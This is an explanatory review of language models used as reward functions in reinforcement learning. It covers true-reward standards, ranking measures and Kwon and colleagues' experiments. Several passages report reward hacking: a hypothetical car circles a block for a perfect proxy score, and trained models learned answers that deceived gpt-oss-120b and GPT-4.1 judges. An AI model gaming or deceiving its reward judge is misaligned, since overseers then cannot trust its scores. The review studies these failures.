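# Language models as reward functions in reinforcement learning, and how close they come to the true reward

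## Rewards, true rewards and how the gap between them is measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. After it acts, the agent receives a number, the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. The agent has to learn from the reward because nobody shows it the right action, whereas in supervised learning people label each example with the correct answer. People have usually written the rule that calculates the reward by hand, but since 2023 researchers have also used large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to supply the number. Judging how well this works requires a standard for what people really want, the true reward, and a measure of how far the language model's number differs from it.

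### Agents, policies and total reward

For a car learning to drive across town, the state is its situation at a given moment (position, speed, the traffic around it). An action, such as steering or braking, leads to a new state and brings a reward. An episode is one complete drive, and a trajectory is the record of it. The policy is the rule the car uses to pick an action in each state. In very small problems a policy can be a lookup table, but it is usually a neural network, and training consists of changing that network.

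A good policy is one with a high expected total reward:

J(policy) = average over episodes of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The formula takes an average because traffic and the policy both involve chance. Many studies simplify this by giving a single reward for the whole episode.

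*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives a driving example in which a safe arrival earns a total of 10, a car that stays parked earns 0, and a crash earns −50. A policy that arrives safely nine times in ten and crashes the other time has an expected total of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, so it ranks above staying parked and below driving safely every time.

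### Why a hand-written reward is not automatically the true one

Those three numbers put the outcomes in a sensible order, but they are a poor guide to driving. A policy that crashes on one trip in six has an expected total of zero, the same as leaving the car where it is. Any lower crash rate gives driving a higher expected total than not driving, even though few people would get into a car that crashed almost that often.

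Published rewards have the same trouble. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to driving and studied ten of them closely. For nine of the ten they could estimate the total for two drives: one that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination, and one in which the car never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash the higher total. Knox and colleagues then worked out how often a car could crash before each reward favoured staying parked. None of the nine demanded safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States, and the strictest would approve a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as their estimate for such a driver. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where road standards hardly apply.)

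Driving is hard to reduce to a formula partly because many things matter at once. Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car. Someone has to measure each of these and decide how much weight to give it relative to the others, and passengers, manufacturers, regulators and pedestrians would not all choose the same weights.

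Much of the value of a drive also becomes clear only at its end, which slows learning, so designers add hints. At least 13 of the 19 publications rewarded some behaviour as a hint, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. But a penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. One kind of hint, potential-based shaping, rewards the change in a progress score between steps and is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, but none of the eight closely studied papers with hints discussed such a guarantee.

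In practice, designers guess a reward, train an agent on it, look at how the agent behaves and adjust the reward. All eight groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues worked this way. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) watched practitioners with advanced degrees tune the eight weights in the reward for a simulated lunar lander. To guide them, five had only the total rewards that their weights gave to sample landings. These five changed the weights 50 times on average, and agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad in 20% of attempts.

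*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) suggests treating a hand-written reward as evidence about what its designer wants. The designer writes a reward that works in the training situations they have in mind, and it may mislead when the agent meets a kind of terrain they never pictured. On this view, a hand-written reward is already a proxy reward, a score that training uses in place of the true one. A language-model reward is another proxy, and it can be better or worse than the hand-written one it replaces.

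### What studies use as the true reward

Researchers have to treat some measure as the true reward, usually a simulator's score, a human verdict or the verdict of a gold-standard judge.

A simulator's score comes from a program that can read the exact state of a simulated world. It takes little compute and gives the same result every time. Some studies construct such a score to represent a person's wishes. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) did this for the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. One of the study's imaginary users rejects any split that gives her less than 30%. Under this rule, each of the agent's decisions is clearly right or wrong. Kwon and colleagues also ran a pilot study with ten human users, partly because the rule cannot show that any real person feels this way.

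A simulator's score also covers only what its programmers included. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study from the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, reports that 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the simulator's reward in a simulated humanoid robot's walking and crawling tasks. Human raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two simple controllers by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned comparable rewards. In another simulation, a robot scratched a patient's itch and scored well, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

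A person watching the robot notices the backward hopping at once. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) relies on human judgment for real robots, where no simulator can supply the state. Its test set has 2,831 robot episodes with human-checked progress scores from 1 to 5, in whole numbers because people can apply these more consistently than a continuous scale. But people cannot see force in a video. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, human ratings of task completion had a correlation of 0.78 with the simulator's score on simple table-top tasks, but only 0.36 on assistive tasks, such as scratching, and 0.26 on humanoid tasks. People also differ over how a task should be done. The study's two raters had a correlation of 0.83 on completion but only 0.54 on naturalness. Both raters were study authors, so these figures are rough.

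A gold-standard judge is a strong language model whose scores an experiment treats as correct. It is most useful for open-ended writing, where no simulator exists and human judgments are slow to collect. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as its gold-standard judge. The paper trained smaller judge models on gpt-oss-120b's scores, which ranged from 0 to 9, and then used the smaller judges to supply the reward for training other language models. Finally, gpt-oss-120b graded those models' answers to 1,000 new prompts. Because the same model provided both the training scores and the final grades, any gap between a small judge's reward and the final grade comes from the small judge's errors rather than from different grading standards.

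A gold-standard judge can itself be wrong. Liu and colleagues found that some of their trained models had learned to write answers that deceived the judge gpt-oss-120b, and that the same trick worked on another judge, GPT-4.1. A high grade from a gold-standard judge is therefore evidence of agreement with that judge, but it doesn't establish that a person would like the answer.

### Learning a reward from labels and comparisons

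Before language models were used as reward functions, the main alternative to a formula was a supervised reward model, which learns from labelled examples to predict the reward. It is still the natural alternative to a language-model reward. If the labels are scores or yes/no verdicts, training one is an ordinary prediction problem. But people often find it easier to say which of two things is better than to score either, so much of the field trains reward models on comparisons.

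The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry formula. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive it from a picture of noisy choice. Suppose that two outcomes A and B have underlying rewards r(A) and r(B). On any one occasion a person perceives each reward with a random error added, and picks whichever seems larger at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow a particular skewed bell curve, the standard Gumbel distribution, then

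P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. It is 0.5 when the rewards are equal, 0.73 for a lead of 1 and 0.95 for a lead of 3. Disagreement therefore becomes less common as the difference grows, which is roughly how people behave.

A reward model assigns a number to each outcome, and the formula turns each pair of numbers into a predicted probability that a person will choose one outcome over the other. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The usual penalty for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the observed choice. This penalty is 0.13 if the model scores the preferred outcome 2 points above the other, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below. When the outcomes are whole trajectories, r(A) is the sum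 of the predicted rewards at each step, so the model can learn a reward for each step from comparisons of whole trajectories.

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes training a chatbot in three steps. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them, and finally use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is commonly a small network on top of the last layer of a pretrained language model (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). Lambert calls the reward model's score "at best a proxy objective".

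There are several reasons for that caution. Zeng and colleagues point out that the comparisons do not determine a unique reward, because adding 10 to the reward for every outcome leaves every predicted probability the same. The assumed noise may also be wrong, particularly when a machine makes the comparisons. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, argue that a model without a noise term may fit a language model's preferences better, and they then look for any reward that reproduces every stated preference. Finally, the reward model learns to compare trajectories but is then used to train an agent, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that this mismatch may lead to inferior policies.

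### How a language model can supply the reward

Pternea, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree*, found 24 studies that combined language models with reinforcement learning. The language model designed the reward in only four of them. The review *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the range of methods has since grown.

- A language model can read a description of an episode and give a verdict, which becomes the reward.
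- It can say which of two situations is better, and a separate reward model can learn from the answers.
- It can write the reward as a program, which then runs without further help from the language model.
- A vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, can score pictures or video of the agent.
- When the agent is itself a language model, a judge model can label its answers in place of human raters.
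- Where a true reward exists but arrives too rarely, designers can keep it and add the model's judgement on top.

All of these need some translation between words and the agent's world. The review gives the example of an instruction to keep an object stable. People understand this easily, but in a simulator it could refer to the object's orientation, the contact force, its visible motion or a mixture of these.

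### The measures

The simplest measure is labelling accuracy, which is how often the proxy reward agrees with the true reward on given behaviour. Kwon and colleagues compute it on the rewards that the language model gives during training. It suits yes-or-no judgements, but on a graded scale it counts an error of one level the same as an error of four.

Mean absolute error is the average distance between the proxy's score and the true score. On the five-level scale of Lee and colleagues, an error of 1 means that the model is one level off on average. The measure counts shifts that may do no harm as errors. A model that rates every episode one level too high has an error of 1, but an agent that receives one reward per episode would learn the same behaviour from its scores as from the true ones.

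Pairwise ranking accuracy avoids this because it depends only on order. It is the share of episode pairs in which the proxy gives the higher score to the episode that is better under the true reward. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

Kendall's rank correlation uses the same pairs on a scale from −1 to 1. Call a pair concordant if both rankings agree on its order, and discordant if they disagree. With P concordant and Q discordant pairs and no ties, the correlation is (P − Q) / (P + Q), which equals twice the ranking accuracy minus one. The version known as tau-b allows for ties:

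τ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

X is the number of pairs tied only under the proxy, and Y is the number tied only under the true ranking. Muslimani and colleagues introduced this measure in 2025 as the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It compares a person's preferences between trajectories with the trajectories' order by total reward, so it requires someone who can compare trajectories but no formula for the true reward. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change it. In the lunar-lander study, six practitioners saw the coefficient while they tuned their reward weights. Agents trained on their rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the group that didn't see it.

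Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues apply the coefficient to rewards that a language model wrote as code for a traffic simulation. Given a very detailed description of the goal, the model's reward reached 1.00 when the goal was a high average speed, but 0.17 when it was to balance speed against safe distances. They prefer the coefficient to a test of the trained agent because training in such simulations takes a lot of computation, and because the coefficient reflects the ranking of all trajectories, not only the best ones. However, their 500 test trajectories came from an agent being trained on the true reward, so they may not include the behaviour that a faulty reward would encourage.

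Agent accuracy measures the outcome of training directly, by counting how often the trained agent's behaviour satisfies the true reward. An agent can also fail because its training was too short or its task too hard, so Kwon and colleagues train the same kind of agent on the true reward as well and, where they have examples to learn from, on a supervised reward model. The gap between the agent trained on the language model's reward and the one trained on the true reward shows how much accuracy is lost by using the proxy. Studies disagree on whether measures that don't require training an agent can predict agent accuracy. Lee and colleagues found that more accurate reward models gave better robot policies, while Liu and colleagues found that a judge's agreement on a fixed test set did not accurately reflect its value in training.

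### Five episodes, and a sixth

Suppose that a language model reads summaries of five drives and scores them from 1 to 5, and that the true scores are known.

| Drive | True score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 4 |

The model is one level off on four drives and right on one, so the mean absolute error is 4/5 = 0.8. Of the ten pairs that five drives make, the model orders eight correctly and reverses two (A and B, D and E). Its ranking accuracy is therefore 8/10 = 0.8, and its Kendall correlation is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

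Labelling accuracy depends on which scores count as success. If a score of 4 or more counts, the model labels all five drives correctly. If only a 5 counts, the model passes D, which failed, and fails E, which succeeded, so its accuracy drops to 0.6. The error on D is a false positive, a high reward for behaviour that failed.

If these were the only ways to drive, training on the model's scores would do modest harm. The agent would aim for drives like D, which the model scores at 5, and get a true score of 4 when 5 was possible.

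Suppose that in a sixth drive, which is not in the sample, the car circles a block near its destination for an hour, smoothly and without touching anything, and never arrives. Its true score is 1, but the model gives it a 5 based on a summary that describes a long, calm drive close to the goal. The figures above don't change, because they cover only drives A to E.

The agent's behaviour does change. A car that tries to drive like D will sometimes meet bad traffic and end up with a drive like C. If that happens once in ten trips, its expected score from the model is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 3 = 4.8. Circling earns 5 every time. Once an agent that maximises the model's score discovers circling, it will do nothing else. This is called reward hacking, where the proxy reward rises while the true reward stalls or falls. Knox and colleagues object that the term blames the agent for correctly optimising a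 flawed reward.

Had the sample included the sixth drive, the measures would have registered it.

| Measure | Drives A to E | With the sixth drive |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling accuracy (success = 4 or more) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.80 | 1.33 |
| Ranking accuracy (pairs with different true scores) | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Kendall correlation (tau-b) | 0.60 | 0.21 |

That is one strange drive among six. In a sample of a thousand, where the other 999 had an average error of 0.8, it would raise the mean absolute error to about 0.803, too small a change to notice, so a larger sample of ordinary driving offers little protection. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* argues more generally that agreement on stored data cannot replace a test of the trained agent, because training changes which situations occur and searches for whatever scores highly. In the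 example, the trained agent gets a perfect 5 from the language model on every trip, but its agent accuracy is zero.

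## Asking the model for a verdict on each episode

In 2023, Kwon and colleagues introduced the most direct method, which uses a language model's verdict on each episode as the reward. They tested it with a version of GPT-3 on three tasks whose true reward they knew.

### From an episode to a reward

Before training, the user states once what they want. A familiar idea, such as an equal split, may need only a phrase, while something harder to define, such as a "versatile" style of negotiation, may need a few examples. After each episode, a program then builds a prompt from four pieces of text:

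1. a description of the task, such as the rules of the game;
2. the user's examples or description;
3. an account of what the agent did in this episode;
4. a question asking whether this behaviour is what the user described.

The simulator stores an episode as numbers, so a small program, hand-written for the task, translates it into words for the third piece of the prompt. It can describe the whole trajectory or only the last state or action. Another hand-written program, the parser, reads the reply. The examples in the prompt are all labeled "Yes" or "No", so the language model almost always replies in the same form, and the parser converts "Yes" to 1 and "No" to 0. If it finds neither word, training skips the episode. The agent receives the 1 or 0 as its reward, updates its policy and starts another episode, while the language model stays unchanged.

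Suppose a user wants a versatile negotiator and supplies three old negotiations, each with a verdict and a short reason. The agent, Alice, finishes a new negotiation in which she made the same offer twice. The translator writes out the offers, and the prompt ends by asking whether Alice was versatile. The language model replies "No", so Alice gets a reward of 0.

The method changes only where the reward comes from, so it works with any reinforcement-learning algorithm. The experiments used text-davinci-002, set to always give its most probable answer. The averages below cover several objectives per task and three training runs with different random seeds.

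| | Ultimatum Game | Matrix games | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling accuracy, language model | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Labelling accuracy, baseline | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Agent accuracy, language-model reward | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Agent accuracy, baseline reward | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Agent accuracy, true reward | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

In the Ultimatum Game and the negotiation, the baseline is a supervised reward model trained on the same few examples that appear in the language model's prompt. The matrix games used no examples, so the baseline there is the same language model without the user's objective in its prompt.

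### The Ultimatum Game: what an explanation adds

The agent in the Ultimatum Game decides whether to accept each offer. If it rejects one, both players get nothing, so an agent that cared only about money would accept every offer. People, however, often reject offers they find unfair. The user with a 30% minimum was one of five that Kwon and colleagues made up. Another wanted at least 60%, two had minimums of $10 and $100, and one rejected anything but an even split.

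The prompt gave ten sample offers, each with a decision and a "Yes" or "No" for whether the decision was right, but did not state the user's rule. The supervised reward model did about as well as the language model, since most of the rules are a single cut-off, which can be located fairly well from ten examples.

The researchers then reduced the prompt to one example and added a short explanation of the verdict. The language model stayed accurate, but the supervised reward model, which takes only numbers and so could not use the explanation, got much worse. These single-example runs must account for much of the supervised model's low average of 0.67.

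When the language model was prompted with a single labelled example, removing the explanation lowered its labelling accuracy by 32 percentage points on average and the agent's accuracy by 29. A single example fits many rules, and a sentence of explanation can narrow them down. For instance, a user who wants an offer of $5 out of $50 rejected may care about the percentage, the dollar amount or any departure from an even split.

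### Matrix games: better agents than labels

In a matrix game, two players each choose between two actions, which gives four possible outcomes, each with a payoff for both players. The study used four textbook cases: the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, Stag Hunt and Battle of the Sexes. The agent's whole task was to pick one of the four outcomes. There were four objectives:

- Total welfare: the outcome has the largest sum of payoffs.
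- Equality: both players get the same.
- Rawlsian fairness, after the philosopher John Rawls: the worse-off player gets as much as possible.
- Pareto-optimality: neither player could gain without the other losing.

The prompt asked a multiple-choice question about which outcomes met the objective and told the language model to think step by step. It ended with the opening words of a definition for the model to complete. The model defined every objective correctly except Rawlsian fairness, which it got partly right. It was less reliable at applying the definitions to the payoffs.

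The language model's answer scored zero if it included any wrong outcome, and it could also lose accuracy by missing a right one. This strict scoring is why the agents, at 0.88, did so much better than the labels, at 0.61. In the version of Chicken in the prompts, the four pairs of payoffs are (2, 2), (1, 3), (3, 1) and (0, 0), and all but the last are Pareto-optimal. If the language model labels only (2, 2) as Pareto-optimal, it misses two of the three right answers, but an agent trained on that label learns to pick (2, 2), which is always right.

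A false positive does more harm than a false negative. If a language model asked for the Rawlsian outcome approves both (2, 2) and (1, 3), the agent has no reason to prefer (2, 2), the correct one. Agents trained on the language model's verdicts were always right on total welfare and equality. They were right 75% of the time on the other two objectives, which is what failing in one of four games would produce.

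The baseline for comparison with the 0.88 is 0.54, which agents reached when trained on labels the language model gave without an objective in the prompt. Those labels were close to random guesses, but several of these questions have more than one right answer. In Chicken, three of the four outcomes tie for the highest total welfare, so an agent that picks at random is right three times in four.

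Because the games are well known, they may have been in the language model's training data. To check whether this affected the results, Kwon and colleagues shuffled the payoffs among the pairs of actions. In the shuffled Chicken, for example, the actions that normally earn each player 2 instead earned one player 3 and the other 1. The shuffle changed neither the four pairs of payoffs nor which of them met each objective, but accuracy fell for most objectives. The language model's lead over the baseline in labelling accuracy shrank from 48 points to 36, so some of its success with the usual order probably came from having memorized the standard games.

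### Negotiation: a baseline that almost always says no

Deal or No Deal is a longer task in which two negotiators, Alice and Bob, divide a few books, hats and balls. Each has a private value for each item and can earn at most 10 points. On each turn, a negotiator can propose a split, insist on one, agree, disagree or end the talks. The talks last up to 100 turns, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Alice first trained on records of human negotiations, then against a Bob whose policy stayed fixed.

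The usual reward in this game is points, but Kwon and colleagues instead rewarded Alice for negotiating in one of four styles. A versatile Alice never makes the same proposal twice, and a stubborn one keeps repeating hers. A competitive Alice ends with more points than Bob, and a push-over ends with fewer. These definitions served as the true reward, but the language model's prompt did not include them. It contained three sample negotiations, each with a verdict and a short explanation.

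Agents trained on the model's verdicts had an accuracy of 0.80, 4 points below agents trained on the true reward. This gap is small compared with the variation across styles and training runs, which had a standard deviation of about 0.3 for both groups of agents. Agents trained on the true reward were not perfect either. In the competitive style, they often pushed the talks into disagreement, where Alice gets nothing and so does not beat Bob. An agent trained on near-perfect labels can therefore outperform them by luck.

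The agents' behaviour differed in the intended ways. The competitive Alice finished 2.9 points ahead of Bob on average, and the push-over Alice finished about 3 points behind him. Within a negotiation, 99% of the versatile Alice's moves were unique, compared with 52% of the stubborn Alice's. In one sample, the stubborn Alice keeps asking for the only hat and one ball, Bob keeps asking for the hat, and both end with nothing. This outcome did not lower Alice's reward, because the reward covered only style.

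The supervised reward model labelled negotiations less accurately than the language model in every style except versatile, where its accuracy was about the same because it answered "No" 96% of the time. About 70% of the training negotiations were not versatile, so a model that always answered "No" would have been right 70% of the time. But it would also have given every negotiation a reward of 0, and an agent cannot learn from a reward that never changes. The supervised model's reward was almost as constant, and the agents trained on it did far worse than those trained on the language model's verdicts.

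### Ten people with styles of their own

In the pilot study, Kwon and colleagues let ten people choose a negotiating style or invent one, without telling them how the study defined any style. Two wanted a versatile agent, four chose styles such as polite or considerate, and four chose styles such as stubborn or ambitious.

Each person looked at ten negotiations by an agent with no particular style, picked three, and said whether Alice had shown their style in each, with a brief explanation. Their answers went into the prompt. The researchers also trained an opposite agent for each person by flipping every "Yes" and "No". The participants then watched both agents in ten new negotiations and rated how well each fitted the style, from 1 to 5. The agents trained on people's actual verdicts averaged 3.72, and the opposite agents 1.56.

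A few verdicts from an ordinary user were enough to move an agent's behavior toward what that user wanted. The study doesn't show how close the agents came, because it compared them with agents trained to do the reverse, which are easy to beat. An agent with no particular style, or one trained on a supervised reward model, would have been harder to beat.

### How far the result reaches

In the negotiation, the supervised reward model was a neural network trained on only three examples, all of which it learned to label perfectly. When Kwon and colleagues gave it more, it needed hundreds of additional labelled negotiations to match the language model. The language model therefore saved several hundred labels per negotiating style. That saving matters a great deal when each user wants something different, but much less when one reward will serve everybody and someone can pay for the labels.

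With enough training data, a supervised reward model can become more accurate than a prompted language model. *AgentRM* (2025) compared the two on interactive tasks by asking which of two situations was closer to the goal. The reward model was more accurate on most tasks, even though it had to score each situation separately while the language model saw both side by side. The language model's accuracy ranged from 42% to 81%, where chance is about 50%.

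The accuracy of the language model's labels can also depend on how the user phrases the prompt. Kwon and colleagues varied their prompt for the stubborn style, which had originally given a labelling accuracy of 0.97. Average accuracy was 0.91 with synonyms for "stubborn", including the archaic "froward", 0.93 with new sample negotiations, and 0.79 with other plausible explanations or none at all. All of these beat the supervised reward model's 0.58. In the Ultimatum Game, leaving out the task description made little difference.

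The choice of language model mattered more. The researchers repeated the negotiation with GPT-2, which is about a hundred times smaller than GPT-3. Its labelling accuracy was 15 points lower, and its agents' accuracy was 49 points lower. GPT-2 also labelled 24 points more accurately than the supervised reward model, but its agents did slightly worse. A modest difference in labelling accuracy can therefore accompany a large difference in the agents' accuracy. Because the choice of model matters so much, results from text-davinci-002, a 2022 model, are a weak guide to what current models can do.

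All the true rewards in the main experiments could be written in a line or two of code. This made it possible to check the verdicts, but a designer who knew such a rule could use it as the reward without a language model. The people who would benefit most can't express what they want as a rule, and only the pilot study looked at such people.

A yes-or-no verdict also carries little information. After a 50-turn negotiation, Alice can't tell from a 0 which turn was the mistake or whether she nearly succeeded. Kwon and colleagues suggest using the probability the language model assigns to its answer as a graded reward.

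In two of the three tasks, the researchers collected the language model's answers in advance to save money. For the Ultimatum Game they stored its verdicts on 50 offers, and for the matrix games they read its answers by hand. An agent trained on a fixed list of answers has little chance to find unusual behaviour that fools the language model, as the circling car does. The language model judged new behaviour as it appeared only in the negotiation, where Alice practised on 250 sets of items, once each. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about what happens when an agent has a long time to search for mistakes in the verdicts.

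### Scores for every step

Later researchers tried to give the agent more information by asking the model for a score at every step. In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) used the language model as the only source of reward and trained ten agents for each setting. In one condition, Llama 3 gave a numerical score to each observation from the game or website. These scores worked nearly as well on short web tasks as the study's best method, which learns a reward from the model's comparisons, but did much worse than that method on NetHack, a dungeon game with long and varied episodes.

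NetHack describes events in short messages, and *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) prompts a language model to judge each one. The model first writes what it knows about the game and what the message means, then labels the message as extremely helpful for progress or not. The prompt has to define "helpful" as helping progress in the game, because a model that took it to mean "informative" would reward the wrong events.

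Several studies from 2025 and 2026 used newer models but added the models' scores to a reward the simulator already supplied. *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Quadros, Silva and Alves, 2025) used a small grid world where the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a green square. The simulator rewards the agent only for reaching the square. At each step, Llama 3.2 read a list of the objects in view and rated from 0 to 10 how much the new situation helped with the goal. The agent also got a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations.

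The researchers conclude that Llama's ratings and the novelty bonus work better together than either does alone. But they trained only three agents with both and three with just the novelty bonus, and the results overlap heavily. With both, one agent barely learned and two reached average rewards of 0.3 to 0.5. With the novelty bonus alone, one agent learned nothing, one reached 0.2 to 0.4, and one passed 0.6, the best result of the six. Six runs that vary this much can't show whether Llama's ratings helped.

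#### Driving on a simulated highway

Anvar and colleagues tested two newer models on highway driving, with results that depended heavily on the model. In *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (Anvar, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Qwen3-14B or Gemma3-12B read the car's speed and its time to collision before and after each action, then scored the action from 0 to 10. The prompt put collisions first but also asked for about 30 metres per second when that was safe. The researchers divided the score by 10 and combined it with the simulator's reward, which favours speed and penalises crashes. If R is the simulator's reward and s the language model's score, both between 0 and 1, the three combinations were:

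- sum: R + s
- average: (R + s) / 2
- centred: R + (s − 0.5), then rescaled to run from 0 to 1

The results below are for the standard highway after 50,000 training steps. A speed score of 0 means 20 metres per second and 1 means 30.

| Reward | Episodes without a crash | Speed score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator only | 89% | 0.68 |
| Sum, Qwen3-14B | 91% | 0.32 |
| Average, Qwen3-14B | 57% | 0.78 |
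| Centred, Qwen3-14B | 80% | 0.70 |
| Sum, Gemma3-12B | 95% | 0.23 |
| Average, Gemma3-12B | 99% | 0.26 |
| Centred, Gemma3-12B | 97% | 0.22 |

The formulas for the three combinations describe almost the same reward. R + (s − 0.5) runs from −0.5 to 1.5, so rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 means adding 0.5 and dividing by 2, which gives the average, (R + s) / 2. The sum is twice the average at every step, so it ranks all policies in the same order. Anvar and colleagues nevertheless treat the combinations as different ways of balancing safety and speed, and they attribute the contrast between the models to different attitudes to risk.

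With Qwen3-14B, two identical formulas resulted in 57% and 80% of episodes without a crash, and the gap was similar in the study's other two traffic scenarios. Something other than the formula must have caused these gaps, perhaps chance in training or variation in the model's scores. The paper gives one result per setting and no spread between training runs, so a change from 89% to 91%, or even to 95%, is too small to count as an improvement.

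The finding that agents drove slowly with Gemma3-12B is much better supported. They were slower than the simulator-only agent in every scenario, with every formula and at both lengths of training. The prompt may have contributed, because it described a longer time to collision as safer, and slowing down usually increases that time. It also left out the neighbouring lanes, although the agent could see them, so the language model had little information for scoring lane changes. Driving slowly also helps an agent avoid collisions in the simulator, because the other cars pull ahead of it.

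An excessively cautious score may come partly from the prompt. In *Human-centric Reward Optimization for Reinforcement Learning-based Automated Driving using Large Language Models* (2024), prompts for different driving styles changed the agents' behaviour. The agent with a conservative prompt changed lanes and sped up least often, and the one with an aggressive prompt sped up most often.

#### Checking individual moves in Connect Four

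In a board game, a program can check each verdict against the rules. Luan, Xin and colleagues (2026) did this in *LocusRL* for Connect Four, where players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. A language model from the GLM family had scored 9,954 moves in advance, and the sign of its score agreed with a rules-based reference for 79.8% of them. However, 556 of the 3,444 moves that were avoidable tactical errors, or about one in six, had a positive score and would have earned the agent a bonus.

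The scores brought no visible benefit. Over ten training seeds, agents that received the scores in addition to the reward for winning won 133 of 200 test games, the same number as agents that received only the reward for winning. This may be partly because few scores reached the agents. Training could use a score only if the exact position and move were in the stored list, which was true for 34% of lookups in the first three training runs.

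Better scores might not have been enough either. In a separate test with three seeds, Luan and colleagues replaced the language model's scores with scores for each move from a sensible-looking set of hand-written rules. These agents won 46.7% of their games, compared with 57.2% for agents rewarded only for winning. Reversing the sign of every rule-based score cut the win rate to 2.8%, so the agents were clearly responding to the extra reward, even though it didn't help them win.

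### Longer episodes and what the model reads

Most of these language models were small enough to run on a single graphics card. Larger ones might judge better, but size alone doesn't remove the problem. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), the much larger Qwen3-235B scored a smaller model's predictions of what would happen next in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. It gave high scores to predictions that showed no real understanding of the game. The test covered only predictions, but a judge that misreads how the game works is likely to misjudge play too.

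Long episodes are also harder to judge. *To Align Long, Plan Short* (2026) trains simulated students, using a language model to score each student's whole sequence of actions against a written profile. It cites a benchmark on which both supervised reward models and judge models lose accuracy sharply as trajectories get longer.

The study takes several precautions against this. The language model fills in a checklist and writes a reason for each item, which makes its errors easier to find. A separate judge, with different prompts and inputs, evaluates the trained students. An ordinary program counts the student's actions beforehand and gives the language model a table of the results, so the model never has to count them.

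## Asking the model which of two situations is better, then training a reward model on the answers

A language model can often tell whether an agent has succeeded, but its scores for intermediate situations are less dependable because the same score can mean different things in different replies. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of how agents learn and combine skills, suggests having the model compare situations instead. A situation that wins most of its comparisons gets a high reward, and one that wins half gets a middling reward. Combining many comparisons produces a finer scale than the model could give directly.

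The other reason for changing the method is that calling a language model at every step takes too long. Agents that learn NetHack train for billions of steps. In *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, a graphics card running Llama 3.1 labelled about 810,000 game messages in the 19 to 20 hours that an agent needed for 2 billion steps. At that rate, one call per step would have taken more than five years. A small reward model, trained on a sample of the language model's answers, is fast enough to compute the reward at every step.

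A small model can also learn from ratings, so this saving doesn't depend on comparisons. Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) used ratings of single trajectories in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, and their method outperformed earlier rewards from vision-language models.

### From pairs to a reward

The usual procedure has six steps:

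1. Collect situations by recording what other agents, or earlier versions of the same agent, encounter.
2. Describe each situation in words.
3. Show the language model two descriptions and ask which is better for the goal, with "neither" as a possible answer.
4. Remove the pairs that produced no usable answer.
5. Train a small network to give each situation a reward, using the Bradley-Terry formula to turn differences in reward into predicted choices.
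6. Train the agent on the network's rewards.

Studies disagree about how to handle ties, where the language model answers that neither situation is better. One option is to keep them and average the penalties for the two possible choices. If the reward model scores one situation 2 points above the other, the penalty for a tie is (0.13 + 2.13) / 2 = 1.13. The penalty is lowest, at 0.69, when the two rewards are equal, so training on a tie pulls them together.

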